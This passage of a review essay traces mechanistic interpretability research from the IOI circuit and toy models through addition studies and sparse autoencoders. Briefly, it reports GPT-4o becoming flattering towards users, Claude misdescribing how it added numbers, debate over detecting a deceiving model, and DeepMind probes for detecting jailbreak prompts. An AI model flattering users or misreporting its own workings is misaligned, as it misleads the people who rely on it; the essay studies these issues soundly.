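Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues objected in 2024 to calling this an illusion. They argued that Makelov's definition would also reject intuitive and desirable explanations, and they attributed the examples to how his team had trained and evaluated its patches. But they agreed that the examples had moved the field forward. Researchers were still using the task to argue about what their main technique can prove, so it is hard to call it saturated.

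Copy suppression and self-repair both began as oddities in the IOI paper. The people who learned most from the circuit kept asking about the parts that did not fit. However, the papers on these two topics are also the ones people remember. For each of them there may be many little-read reports of one more circuit, which nobody has counted.

### Othello

Repetition is easier to find in the work on Othello, where several papers have tested whether a network trained on moves represents the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* tested this again in 2025. Agreement between separate teams has some value, since the first account of how the network stored the board was wrong. But after linear probes had reached 99.6% accuracy, another probe of the same kind could add little.

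A harder question was how the network works out the board from the moves. In 2024 a group including Adam Karvonen and Can Rager concluded that it had learned a "bag of heuristics". They found many separate rules, each covering a particular move and the state of a few nearby squares, instead of one general procedure for flipping discs. This changed the meaning of the earlier result, since a network can keep an accurate record of the board without having learned the rules in the compact form a person would use.

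Karvonen, Rager and colleagues then used Othello and chess to test sparse autoencoders. Nobody has a complete list of the concepts that a language model uses, so it is hard to tell whether an autoencoder's dictionary has missed any. For a board game, much of the list can be written in advance, including facts such as whether a knight is on a particular square. The team measured how many of these facts had a matching dictionary entry and how well the entries could reconstruct the whole board. The autoencoders recovered less of the board than linear probes did. The study used the board representation as a known answer to check the autoencoders against, rather than presenting it as a new finding.

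### Solved problems as shared tests

Researchers also use IOI as a known result for checking interpretability methods. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) set up a benchmark for comparing these methods on four tasks. They chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively, and added a simple multiple-choice task and a set of school science questions because researchers had not. In a footnote, they warn that working on the same tasks can lead people to improve their scores on a narrow set of examples, and that new tasks can show whether the progress is real.

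One part of the benchmark tests how well a method finds circuits. Mueller and colleagues score a circuit $C$ by comparing it with the full network $N$ and an empty circuit, in which they have replaced every component's normal activation:

$$f = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is a difference in logits, as in the original IOI work. A score of 1 means the circuit behaves like the full network by this measure. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as the Negative Name Mover Heads. Leaving them out is fine for finding only the helpful parts, but not for explaining the whole mechanism. Earlier papers had used "faithfulness" for both aims, so Mueller and his co-authors gave each its own measure. They also tested circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, so that a method could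 not do well just by choosing a convenient size.

The results show why a single famous task makes a poor test. On the measure that compares a circuit's behaviour with the network's, 0 is perfect and random circuits scored about 0.7. Testing each connection separately by activation patching scored 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 Small, the best result of any method, but 0.49 on the same task in Qwen-2.5, another small language model. A faster approximation scored 0.03 on both. Anyone who had tested only IOI in GPT-2 Small would have picked the wrong method for Qwen.

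Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have done poorly because it was slow and they ran it on fewer examples. It also tests connections one at a time, but removing several together can have a different effect. They also checked the methods on a network they had trained to contain a known IOI circuit. A perfect method would score 1 on this test. The best method scored 0.81, random circuits scored 0.44, and exact patching scored 0.28.

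Another part of the benchmark tests whether a method can locate a specific piece of information, such as the position of the right answer in a list of choices. Distributed alignment search, which uses a proposed explanation to train the directions it looks for, did best. Geiger had helped develop it, and it was one of the methods Makelov's team had questioned. The entries of sparse autoencoders did no better than the ordinary numbers in an activation vector.

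Arithmetic provides the strongest evidence against the idea that these topics are used up. Mueller and colleagues looked for the part of a model that records whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. The methods did no better than chance in Gemma 2 and showed only faint signs of success in Llama 3.1. The models may not use carrying at all, in which case there was nothing to find. Either way, years of papers on small arithmetic networks had not produced a reliable account of this step in larger ones.

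The benchmark also helps explain why researchers kept returning to IOI. GPT-2 Small answered 92% of the public IOI test examples correctly, but no more than 9% of the examples for any other task. People who wanted a small, familiar model therefore had few tasks to choose from. Mueller and colleagues kept a private test set with names and objects that do not appear in the public data. This stops a method from relying on particular names, but people can still design methods that happen to suit IOI.

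### Nanda's verdict and the work that continued

By September 2025 Nanda no longer recommended much of the work he had once encouraged, including the study of algorithmic toy models. He described that research, including his own work on modular addition, as a past fad. He wrote that researchers already knew such networks are sometimes interpretable, and he doubted that more specific findings would carry over to real models because the tasks are so artificial.

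He was a little kinder to IOI-style circuits. He still thought newcomers should learn activation patching, and that it had been worth showing that anyone could find a circuit at all. But once researchers had a list of the attention heads responsible for a task, they often had no clear next step. The heads usually did more than one thing, the simple explanation was usually incomplete, and researchers lacked the tools to investigate further. He said that with so many circuits already published, finding another was no longer enough, and a new paper would have to use the circuit to reveal something less obvious about the model.

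This is a striking change, since he had asked for at least twenty well-understood circuits in his earlier list. His criticism is also more credible because it was of his own research. He still told beginners not to worry about novelty in their first throwaway projects.

The record supports Nanda's view of new circuits more than his view of the problems themselves. Research on copy suppression and self-repair built on the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, and Nanda co-wrote papers on both. Those papers would meet his new standard because they used a known circuit to discover something about the model that the original paper had not explained. A report that the same kinds of heads complete a different sentence template probably would not meet it.

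Other researchers still use small settings, for reasons that his criticism does not fully answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's usual tests lead to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its answers perfectly.

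Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that could be carrying out each algorithm's steps. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. They tested each match by changing the activations and seeing whether the output changed as it should under that algorithm. Both algorithms had matches that passed perfectly, 159 in total.

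A researcher who found one of these explanations would have had perfect evidence for it and no reason to look for the others. The same weakness had appeared with the IOI circuit and Casper's transformer, but in those cases nobody could list all the alternatives. GPT-2 Small's 32,000 connections allow $2^{32{,}000}$ subsets, too many for any computer to check. Méloux and his co-authors don't insist on a unique explanation. They suggest that it may be enough for an explanation to predict the network's behaviour or help people control it, or that researchers could require it to pass several kinds of test.

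McCracken and colleagues returned to a toy model for a more traditional reason, which was to find out whether networks with different designs learn the same abstract method. Modular addition let them train many networks and compare the results with a mathematical theory, which they hope to extend to other groups. Other papers, such as *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), kept using IOI for convenience.

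Nanda's doubt about whether specific findings carry over applies fully to McCracken's theory, which so far covers a task with an unusually tidy mathematical structure. It applies much less to the XOR experiment, in which Méloux and colleagues tested the standards that researchers use to accept an explanation. If those standards can't single out one explanation in a network with six hidden neurons, there is no good reason to assume that they will in a larger one.

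## Did easy settings draw research away from what matters in real models?

Since 2023, critics have said that research on small networks and simple tasks suffers from streetlight bias, which means choosing problems because they are easy to study rather than because anyone needs the answers. They have also said that this research draws newcomers in.

Critics make three different complaints, which people often confuse. Some say that findings from easy settings don't hold in ordinary language models. Some accept that the findings might hold but say they do nothing to make AI safer. Others say the people involved could have spent their time better. A mechanism could exist in every language model and still be useless for safety, so evidence on one complaint doesn't settle the others.

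### Casper's critique

In February 2023, Casper reviewed several of the field's best-known papers, including the modular addition and IOI studies. He asked why researchers had picked these tasks, since none seemed especially important for AI safety and the researchers had not argued that they were. Researchers who can choose any task can try several and publish the one with a tidy answer. Casper warned that some of the results could amount to p-hacking, in which a scientist runs many analyses and reports only the one that works.

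Casper also thought the tasks gave researchers an unrealistic advantage, because a person could guess the solutions. For example, a person can write the three-line IOI rule without examining GPT-2 Small. But people use neural networks for problems they can't write a program to solve, so he expected serious failures in advanced systems to have mechanisms that nobody would guess.

His complaint about human effort follows from this. To explain a network, somebody has to come up with a good hypothesis about how it works, and in these studies experts managed to do that by hand because the tasks were easy. Casper concluded that AI safety researchers doing mechanistic work should prioritize only automating the search for hypotheses. One commenter thought this set the bar too high and wrote that people could still contribute ideas as long as the human work grew very slowly with the size of the network,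 for instance with its logarithm. Making a network a thousand times larger would then add only a fixed amount of work.

The point about guessing applies much better to IOI than to modular addition. A person adding 50 and 80 modulo 113 would subtract 113 from the total, whereas the network used rotations. Lee Sharkey, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues note in their 2025 review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect. Casper and Nanda are both co-authors, though the review carries a caveat that its views may not be those of every author. Nanda and colleagues chose modular addition to explain grokking, a scientific aim that had little to do with safety.

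Casper thought the modular addition study left little room for doubt about how its network worked, and he praised the removal tests in the IOI paper. He also accepted that researchers need to explore and play with toy models. But he objected that such work took up most of the field's effort, and he asked people doing it to explain how it could plausibly lead to something practical.

### A sentence that breaks the IOI rule

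Casper showed how narrow the IOI task was with a three-name example: "Alice reminded Bob that it was Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wanted roller skates ...". The model has to supply the next name. The IOI rule discards Bob and Charlie because each appears twice, which leaves Alice, but Casper reported that GPT-2 Small correctly answers Charlie.

GPT-2 Small must therefore use more than this rule to work out who receives something. That is consistent with Wang and colleagues' main results, which were for templates with two names, only one of them repeated. But the behavior they explained is much narrower than the name "indirect object identification" suggests.

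Casper checked only the model's answer, so his example doesn't show what the circuit does with this sentence. The 26 heads might push towards Alice but be outweighed by other heads that connect Charlie with the skates. Or the Name Mover Heads might attend to Charlie for a reason absent from the original prompts. A beginner could start to find out by patching those heads on this sentence.

Casper also doubted that a circuit's success in isolation proves much. He cited a 2020 study in which Ramanujan and colleagues took networks with random weights and deleted connections until the remainder could do a task. The intact networks had not been doing the task, so deleting most of a network can create an ability as well as reveal one. Casper asked whether deletion could have created the IOI circuit's ability too.

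One commenter objected that toy problems in science have often led to theories that help solve real problems. Casper did not dispute this in general, but replied that toy problems in interpretability are easier in an important way, because people can think of the hypotheses themselves. He added that after about six years of work on circuits, he saw no clear trend towards tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives.

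Gregor Mendel's peas are the kind of example that would support the commenter's argument. They became important because other organisms turned out to inherit traits by similar rules. Toy networks would matter for the same reason if models trained on ordinary text contain similar mechanisms.

### Addition in language models

Researchers have tested this most thoroughly for addition. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, on addition problems written in ordinary English, each with two numbers no larger than 260. The model got 99.7% of new problems right.

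The team found that the model adds numbers using waves, as the modular addition network does. For 15 + 93, a wave that peaks at every tenth number raises the scores of 98, 108, 118 and all the other numbers ending in 8. A wave with a period of 2 raises the scores of even numbers. Waves with very long periods raise the scores of all the numbers near 108 by similar amounts. When the model adds these waves together, 108 gets the highest score.

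To check that the model depends on the waves, Zhou and colleagues removed either the long ones (periods above about 10) or the short ones from different parts of the network. The table shows the model's accuracy after each removal.

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer, and the attention layers mainly determine its last digit. Removing the long waves from the MLPs led to errors of 10, 50 or 100, but the model still got the last digit right. When the short waves were removed from the attention layers, the errors were smaller than 6.

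Zhou and colleagues also trained the same design from random weights on only these sums. It reached 94.4% accuracy, often missed by one, and had none of the short waves. GPT-2 Small trained from scratch reached only 54%, but it scored 100% in all five runs when they gave it the number vectors that the original GPT-2 Small had learned from ordinary text. A researcher who had studied only networks trained on these sums would have misunderstood how GPT-2 XL adds. The toy model of modular addition was a better guide, although its task was less like the real one.

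*Convergent Evolution* (2026) offers a likely explanation. In models that learn addition from scratch, how numbers are split into tokens determines whether the circular pattern appears. If each token holds three digits, the last token in the answer to 1,234 + 5,878 is 112, the remainder when 234 + 878 = 1,112 is divided by 1,000. The network has to do modular addition to get that token right. If the whole answer fits into one token, as it did for Zhou and colleagues, the network can use several other methods, and the pattern it learns varies with the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts its weights.

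Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the same structure in three models without any extra training on sums. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they could describe each number $a$ inside the models fairly well with $a$ itself and four pairs of values:

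$$\cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

Each pair places the number on a circle, and $a$ places it along a straight line. Together, a circle and a line make a helix. For 36 + 59, the circle with a period of 10 puts 36 at 6/10 of a turn and 59 at 9/10. These add up to one full turn and 5/10, so the answer ends in 5. On the circle with a period of 100, 36/100 and 59/100 of a turn add up to 95/100. That circle starts again for sums of 100 or more, but the straight line can show how large the sum is.

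Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the description by activation patching. For instance, they could run a model on 12 + 59, replace its activation for 12 with the one the helix predicts for 36, and measure how much the logit for 95 rose. At the best layer of GPT-J, the average rise was 7.21. Patching in the model's own activation gave a rise of 8.34, while a polynomial curve with as many terms as the helix gave only 3.09.

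Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. But they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect that GPT-J uses the trigonometric identities that Nanda and colleagues proposed for the modular addition network. So the evidence for circles is much better than the evidence that GPT-J adds by rotating them. The helix for the sum had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B, which may use other methods alongside it.

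This discovery was not fully independent. Tegmark had co-written "The Clock and the Pizza", and the researchers thank Nanda for suggestions, so they knew what to look for. However, patching in a helix fitted to the numbers in a random order did not help the model, which suggests they weren't finding circles wherever they looked. Nanda had guessed in his problem list that nothing specific to the sines and cosines would carry over to other problems, which was too pessimistic for ordinary addition at least.

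### Algorithm or bag of heuristics?

A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, and covered subtraction, multiplication and division as well as addition. In Llama 3 8B, they found a circuit that accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these problems. Only about 200 neurons in each of its later MLPs mattered much.

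Most of those neurons respond to simple patterns. For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180. Others respond when the first number is even, whatever the second number is. Some neurons directly raise the logits of answers that fit their pattern, each by a small amount, and the right answer gets the highest logit because it fits many patterns at once. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, the same description the Othello researchers had used.

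The team matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one pattern. Switching off all the neurons for a pattern cut accuracy on problems that fitted it by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. Some of the matching was loose. They drew up the list of patterns by looking at the neurons, and counted a neuron as a match if a little over 60% of the relevant problems overlapped.

Much of the disagreement with Kantamneni and Tegmark is about how to describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 follows a heuristic, but it also picks out one point on the circle with period 10. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180 may respond to part of a longer wave. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with values predicted from helices, the neurons kept about 75% of their performance.

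It is still unclear whether the neurons form one organised procedure. Nikankin and colleagues think they don't, and regard the waves as only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark think they do for addition, but the step missing from their account is where that organisation would be. Their helix also did worse than a standard statistical summary of the activations when the models had to divide, multiply by 1.5 or solve a simple equation. So the evidence doesn't fully support the claim that the model adds like a clock, and that claim doesn't cover arithmetic in general.

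Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models, found something between the two accounts. For 36 + 59, one path in the network estimates the size of the answer while another works out the last digit from something like a memorised table. According to a personal review of the full paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, one entry in this table responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had done the sum, Claude described the school method of carrying the one.

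This split looks a lot like the one in GPT-2 XL, where long waves gave the size and short waves gave the last digit. It may also explain why Mueller and colleagues had so much trouble finding a carried one in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, since a model can estimate the total and look up the last digit without storing the carry separately.

The newest evidence comes from questions that aren't written as sums. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that a Llama model uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts such as months. The researchers trained probes on plain addition to find waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. They then used these probes to change the number encoded in the model's activations during the cyclic tasks, and the model's answers changed. The probes weren't trained on those tasks, so this is good evidence that the model uses the same number system for plain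 addition and cyclic concepts.

The result also shows a risk in extrapolating from the toy network. Counting months is addition modulo 12, so someone who knew only the original result would expect circles that fit a cycle of 12. The researchers instead found circles that fit base 10, the system people use to write numbers. The model used sines and cosines, as the toy network did, but for a different purpose.

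### The IOI circuit on changed prompts

Research on IOI began with a model trained on ordinary text, so the question for this task is whether the explanation holds for other sentences. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested it on prompts where the three-line rule should fail. In one, John and Mary went to the store, Mary was happy, and the prompt ended with "John gave a drink to". Both names appear twice, so the rule discards both and gives no answer. In another, Mary appears three times and John twice, so a circuit that suppresses the most repeated name should wrongly answer "John".

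The table gives the average logit difference between the right and wrong names for all of GPT-2 Small and for the published circuit alone.

| Prompt | Whole model | Circuit alone | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

GPT-2 Small still gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, but the margin shrinks each time. When the prompt mentions Mary twice, the model's average logit difference corresponds to odds of about 8 to 1. The circuit should have failed completely, but it does much better than the model it is supposed to explain.

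Nainani and colleagues traced this to how researchers test circuits. In the original prompts only John repeats, so the published circuit includes only the connections that carry information from the second "John" to the heads that detect repeated names. The test replaces all activity outside the circuit with its average. On the new prompts, this blocks the signal that Mary has repeated too, so the circuit detects only John's repetition, suppresses John and answers "Mary" every time.

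In the full model, nothing blocks the second "Mary". One of the S-Inhibition Heads, which normally attends to the repeated "John", splits its attention between the two names, and the model's prediction becomes less certain. So the test had effectively given the circuit the answer. This is close to Casper's worry, because removing the rest of the network produced an ability the full model lacks.

The heads generalised better than the rule. Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the changed prompts, and the circuits they found included every head in the original. These circuits also shared 92% of their connections with the original when Mary's name appeared twice, and 85% when it appeared three times. The added connections came from the extra names. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, which is fair for its parts, but the three-line rule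 that most beginners learn does not explain how GPT-2 Small handles these sentences.

All these prompts are still short stories about John and Mary. In an online discussion of Redwood Research's methods, one of its employees doubted that studying IOI was much more interesting than studying a small model trained on the same kind of prompt. The employee had skimmed tens of thousands of passages of web text and thought that doing well on this exact task would hardly matter for a language model.

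The other person in the discussion said they might prefer the small model. In a language model, many circuits share the same components, and a narrow set of prompts activates only some of them, so an explanation that looks complete may fail on other text. In a network trained on one task, a researcher can at least examine everything it does. The results of Nainani and colleagues support this argument. They also show that researchers who study only one kind of sentence are still limited to what is easy to study, even when they use a real language model.

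### Usefulness for AI safety

None of this shows that the findings help make AI safer. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that they mostly don't. Segerie had taught interpretability to newcomers, and he told readers he had deliberately overstated his claims to start a discussion.

Segerie mainly criticised the hope that interpretability would expose a model that was deceiving people. He couldn't see how understanding something like the IOI circuit would help. The circuit explains why GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary" rather than "John", but not why those two names are the candidates. A complete list of a model's parts might not help either. If one part responds to pictures of guns, the model may be dangerous, or it may just be good at recognising guns. Segerie expected that if a company discovered deception in one of its models,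 it would probably do so by prompting the model and reading its answers.

He also complained that interpretability explains things after people have discovered them by other means. Researchers noticed grokking by watching accuracy, for example, and worked out the mechanism later. That is true, but understanding the mechanism then let Nanda and colleagues track progress that accuracy did not show, so it did more than explain a known result. However, they first had to study a finished network to know what to track, which would be a serious drawback if the finished network were dangerous.

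Christopher Potts, who studies language and AI at Stanford University, is more hopeful. His *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) replies to critics who said the field had produced no improvements. One of his examples is induction heads, which helped researchers design better state space models, an alternative to transformers. Nanda and colleagues first found these heads in two-layer networks, so in this case research on very small models led to something practical.

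Segerie had used the same example two years earlier as evidence of harm. He feared that what researchers learned about networks would help companies build more powerful systems before it helped anyone control them. Both men think the discovery was useful, but they disagree about whether that kind of usefulness is good. Someone who wants AI development to slow down would rather a toy result had no use than led to a better architecture.

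Potts conceded that interpretability had not come close to making AI safer, and that he had no success story to point to. His example was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely flattering towards users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for the flattery. Potts said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on testing its behaviour for now. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to become less reliable as the stakes rise.

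Potts also accepted part of the streetlight criticism. He urged researchers to analyse problems that really matter, instead of demonstrating a method on a toy problem and hoping that somebody else will use it for something important. White-box tools have since had some success in auditing games, but the studies of addition and IOI described here did not test whether their findings could catch or prevent dangerous behaviour. Their results are good evidence about how models work, but for now the argument that they will improve safety depends on what researchers might do with them later.

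### Whether newcomers had something better to do

Segerie also called interpretability a honeypot for junior researchers, because it strongly attracts them and, in his view, most of them would do more good elsewhere. At the end of the ARENA course in June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects were about interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons. Interpretability streams at MATS were among the hardest to get into, and Segerie said that many people tried hard, were turned down and lost motivation. He admitted that he had steered too many people towards the subject himself.

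These figures show that interpretability was very popular with beginners, but not how many of their projects used toy models, since a project on a large language model would count too. They also don't show that the beginners would have done better work on something else. Segerie suggested tests for dangerous abilities, research on adversarial attacks, and technical work to support regulation, some of which would suit a newcomer. But the quick feedback and ready-made software that attracted people to interpretability also helped them finish projects, and a more important topic might not have offered the same help.

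Segerie's argument for variety is harder to answer. Even someone who thinks interpretability is the most promising area might not want 14 of 16 new projects to be in it, given how uncertain everyone is about which research will matter. Segerie still wrote that some people should probably keep working on interpretability.

In a later online discussion, one participant thought all newcomers should hear that established AI safety research is bound to suffer from the streetlight effect, because people choose topics that are tractable. Another replied that "none of the topics are under the streetlight until someone builds the streetlight". This person argued that very few people worked on interpretability, so important questions might be unexplored only because nobody had got to them yet.

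The critic thought it was probably somewhat true that people can start with simple problems to build up knowledge, skills and tools for the hard ones. But the critic distinguished work that might lead to the hard problems from work on them, and saw little sign that researchers were moving towards the hard problems fast enough. Even a switch to large language models would not count as progress for this critic, because those models are too unlike the future systems that people fear.

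The research on addition is a fair test of whether easy settings drew researchers away from what matters in real models. Between 2023 and 2026 it moved from a one-layer network to GPT-2 XL, then to models with six to eight billion parameters and a commercial version of Claude. The researchers left the easiest setting and corrected the original account as they went, but after three years they were still studying how models add.

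## Did sparse autoencoders and larger models end the repetition?

Project lists for newcomers changed faster than the research on addition did. Sharkey (2024) published *A List of 45+ Mech Interp Project Ideas* on 18 July 2024. It contained projects that his team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had thought of but could not all take on. The team wrote that Nanda's list, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, had been very useful to people entering the field, but was over a year and a half old and had many ideas that were no longer at the frontier. Nanda agreed in the comments, and a reader suggested that he warn people. The next day he added a note to his list saying he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems. As an example of what it lacked, he gave sparse autoencoders, which he thought were one of the more interesting areas of research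 at the time.

SAEs dominated the new list. By a rough count, Apollo Research put 23 of its 46 ideas under basic research on SAEs and similar dictionaries, and at least seven of the others used them too. Some of the ideas would have been familiar to users of the old list. One was to explain IOI again with dictionary entries and stricter tests. Another used GPT-2, though the team wanted people to try even smaller models. A commenter suggested studying dictionaries in a network that finds the largest number in a list, a task similar to one of Nanda's A-rated exercises.

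A commenter largely answered at least one of Apollo's project ideas. A dictionary entry can't have a negative strength, so a concept with two opposite directions might need two entries, and Apollo suggested looking for such pairs in language models. The commenter checked a dictionary of 256,000 entries trained on GPT-4 and found only 286 with a nearly opposite partner. The same commenter noted that a published appendix already answered another of Apollo's questions. Few beginners could have trained a dictionary on GPT-4, and a newcomer who picked either project might have spent weeks on something a better-equipped researcher already knew.

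Nanda's own trainees had both old and new projects to choose from. In *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About*, a call for applicants with a deadline of 28 February 2025, he put reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, first among his interests. People in his exploration phase later shared a sheet of possible projects. The sheet probably dates from spring 2025, because one participant described Anthropic's research from that March as recent. The table shows how many people put their names beside some of the tasks.

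| Circuit or toy-model task | Names | SAE task | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial on the IOI circuit | 12 | Tutorial on SAEs | 4 |
| Tutorial on modular addition | 8 | Work out what activates one dictionary entry | 7 |
| Tutorial on the Othello network | 7 | Build a circuit from dictionary entries | 7 |
| Look for a new circuit in GPT-2 Small | 4 | Train an SAE on a language model with existing software | 0 |

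All three results behind the original starter projects were still included, and IOI was among the few tasks marked as high-value. But they were now tutorials with worked solutions rather than research projects. Twelve people also signed up to study how a small Gemma model adds, with Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix paper as suggested reading. Signing up indicated interest, not finished work, and some people signed up for nearly everything. The participants' own proposals mostly covered newer subjects, such as signs of deception in a 405-billion-parameter model.

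### Why researchers wanted better parts

One attention head often performs several functions, so researchers hoped dictionary entries would make better circuit components. If an entry is active only at the second mention of a name, a researcher who finds it in a circuit knows what information the model is using there and can expect the entry to mean the same in other text.

Many researchers acted on this hope. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which Nanda leads, mainly aimed to scale SAEs to larger models and study their basic properties during this period. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, reports that the team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and mostly judged them by how accurately they could rebuild activations from a small number of entries. The team found versions that did better by this measure, but nobody knew how small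 the error had to be for a dictionary to be useful. The team felt that in the six months after Anthropic's first big SAE result it had learned little about whether the method could do what people wanted.

### A test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported on using SAEs for a practical task. They wanted to detect harmful requests to a language model, including those disguised with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round the model's safety training.

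The usual tool for this is a linear probe, like the ones researchers had used to read the Othello board. The team compared it with probes that could use only a few dictionary entries, and expected these to do better on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A probe that can use thousands of numbers may fit accidental quirks of its training examples. Limiting it to a few meaningful entries, perhaps for danger or violence, should reduce that risk.

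Smith and his co-authors trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and checked them on another 1,014 of the same kind. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks the probes had not been trained on. The team also included harmless requests that looked harmful, some of which asked the model to count the words in a dangerous request or repeat it in capitals. A probe that only detected alarming words would wrongly flag them. The activations came from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a model more than seventy times the size of GPT-2 Small.

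The team scored each probe by how often it ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. An SAE probe with a single dictionary entry could not fit its training data. With around 20 entries, the SAE probe was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

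Part of the problem was that the SAEs had lost information. A linear probe trained on an SAE's reconstructions of the activations scored 0.0018 lower on familiar prompts than one trained on the original activations, and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts. An SAE could therefore do almost perfectly in an ordinary test while discarding information that mattered for a new jailbreak.

Smith and colleagues were unsure what else had gone wrong. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, or it may be one that the SAEs had learned badly. They also realised that a dictionary may have easily understood entries for misleading clues. If most harmful examples in the training data happen to end with a bracket, an entry for closing brackets will cause the probe to make mistakes.

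The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data. Early on, one of the entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the team discovered that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They cleaned the data before the final comparison, which also helped the linear probe, so the results understate what the SAEs contributed. The results also come from only one task and one model.

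Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked at a wider range of tasks and reached a similar conclusion. They tried conditions they thought should favor SAEs, such as few training examples or many wrong labels, but the SAE probes did not consistently beat the alternatives. SAEs could reveal misleading patterns in a dataset, but so could simpler methods, such as running a linear probe over a large body of text and reading the passages that score highest.

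Nanda is a co-author of both studies, and Engels later joined his team. The results are more believable because they come from people who had invested heavily in SAEs and still reported that they didn't work as hoped. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Engels and his co-authors, who had really wanted SAEs to win, write that promising results had repeatedly fooled them, and that the advantage disappeared each time they looked hard for a strong alternative. A beginner who stopped at the first promising result would have had a publishable paper with the wrong conclusion.

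DeepMind's team lowered the priority of SAE research. It did not call the method useless, and it said no single negative result should change anyone's mind very much. But it had expected a big step forward for interpretability to produce clear successes somewhere, and several groups had looked for them and found surprisingly few.

### Patterns in a network that had learned nothing

Another result cast doubt on what the dictionary entries meant. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues found that SAEs also produce entries that look interpretable when trained on untrained transformers, which have random weights and have learned nothing about names or French.

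A random network still receives real text, and its activations differ from one word to another. An SAE can find an entry that responds to a particular word because the text contains that word, whether or not the network uses it for anything. Apollo's list had included a project to show that dictionary entries reflect the model and not just the data.

A readable label isn't enough to show that a dictionary entry matters to the model. A researcher needs to change the entry and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected from the label, or at least compare the dictionary with one from a random network. Some of a trained model's entries can still matter even if others merely reflect the text.

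Smith and colleagues found a related weakness in how researchers scored whole dictionaries. The common method had an AI model write an explanation of each entry and use it to predict how strongly the entry would respond to other text. Researchers scored each entry by how well the predictions matched its real responses, then averaged the scores. A dictionary of 100,000 entries would have an excellent average if 97,000 of them each responded to one rare pair of words, even if the other 3,000 were incomprehensible and jointly reproduced nearly all of the raw activations. Smith and colleagues recommended giving more weight to entries that are active more often.

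*Sparse Coding*, part of a 2025 review of AI safety research, lists the random-transformer paper among the main critiques of SAEs. Another paper on its list reports that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Méloux and colleagues had found a similar ambiguity in their tiny XOR network, so using SAE features had not made explanations unique.

### The second fad

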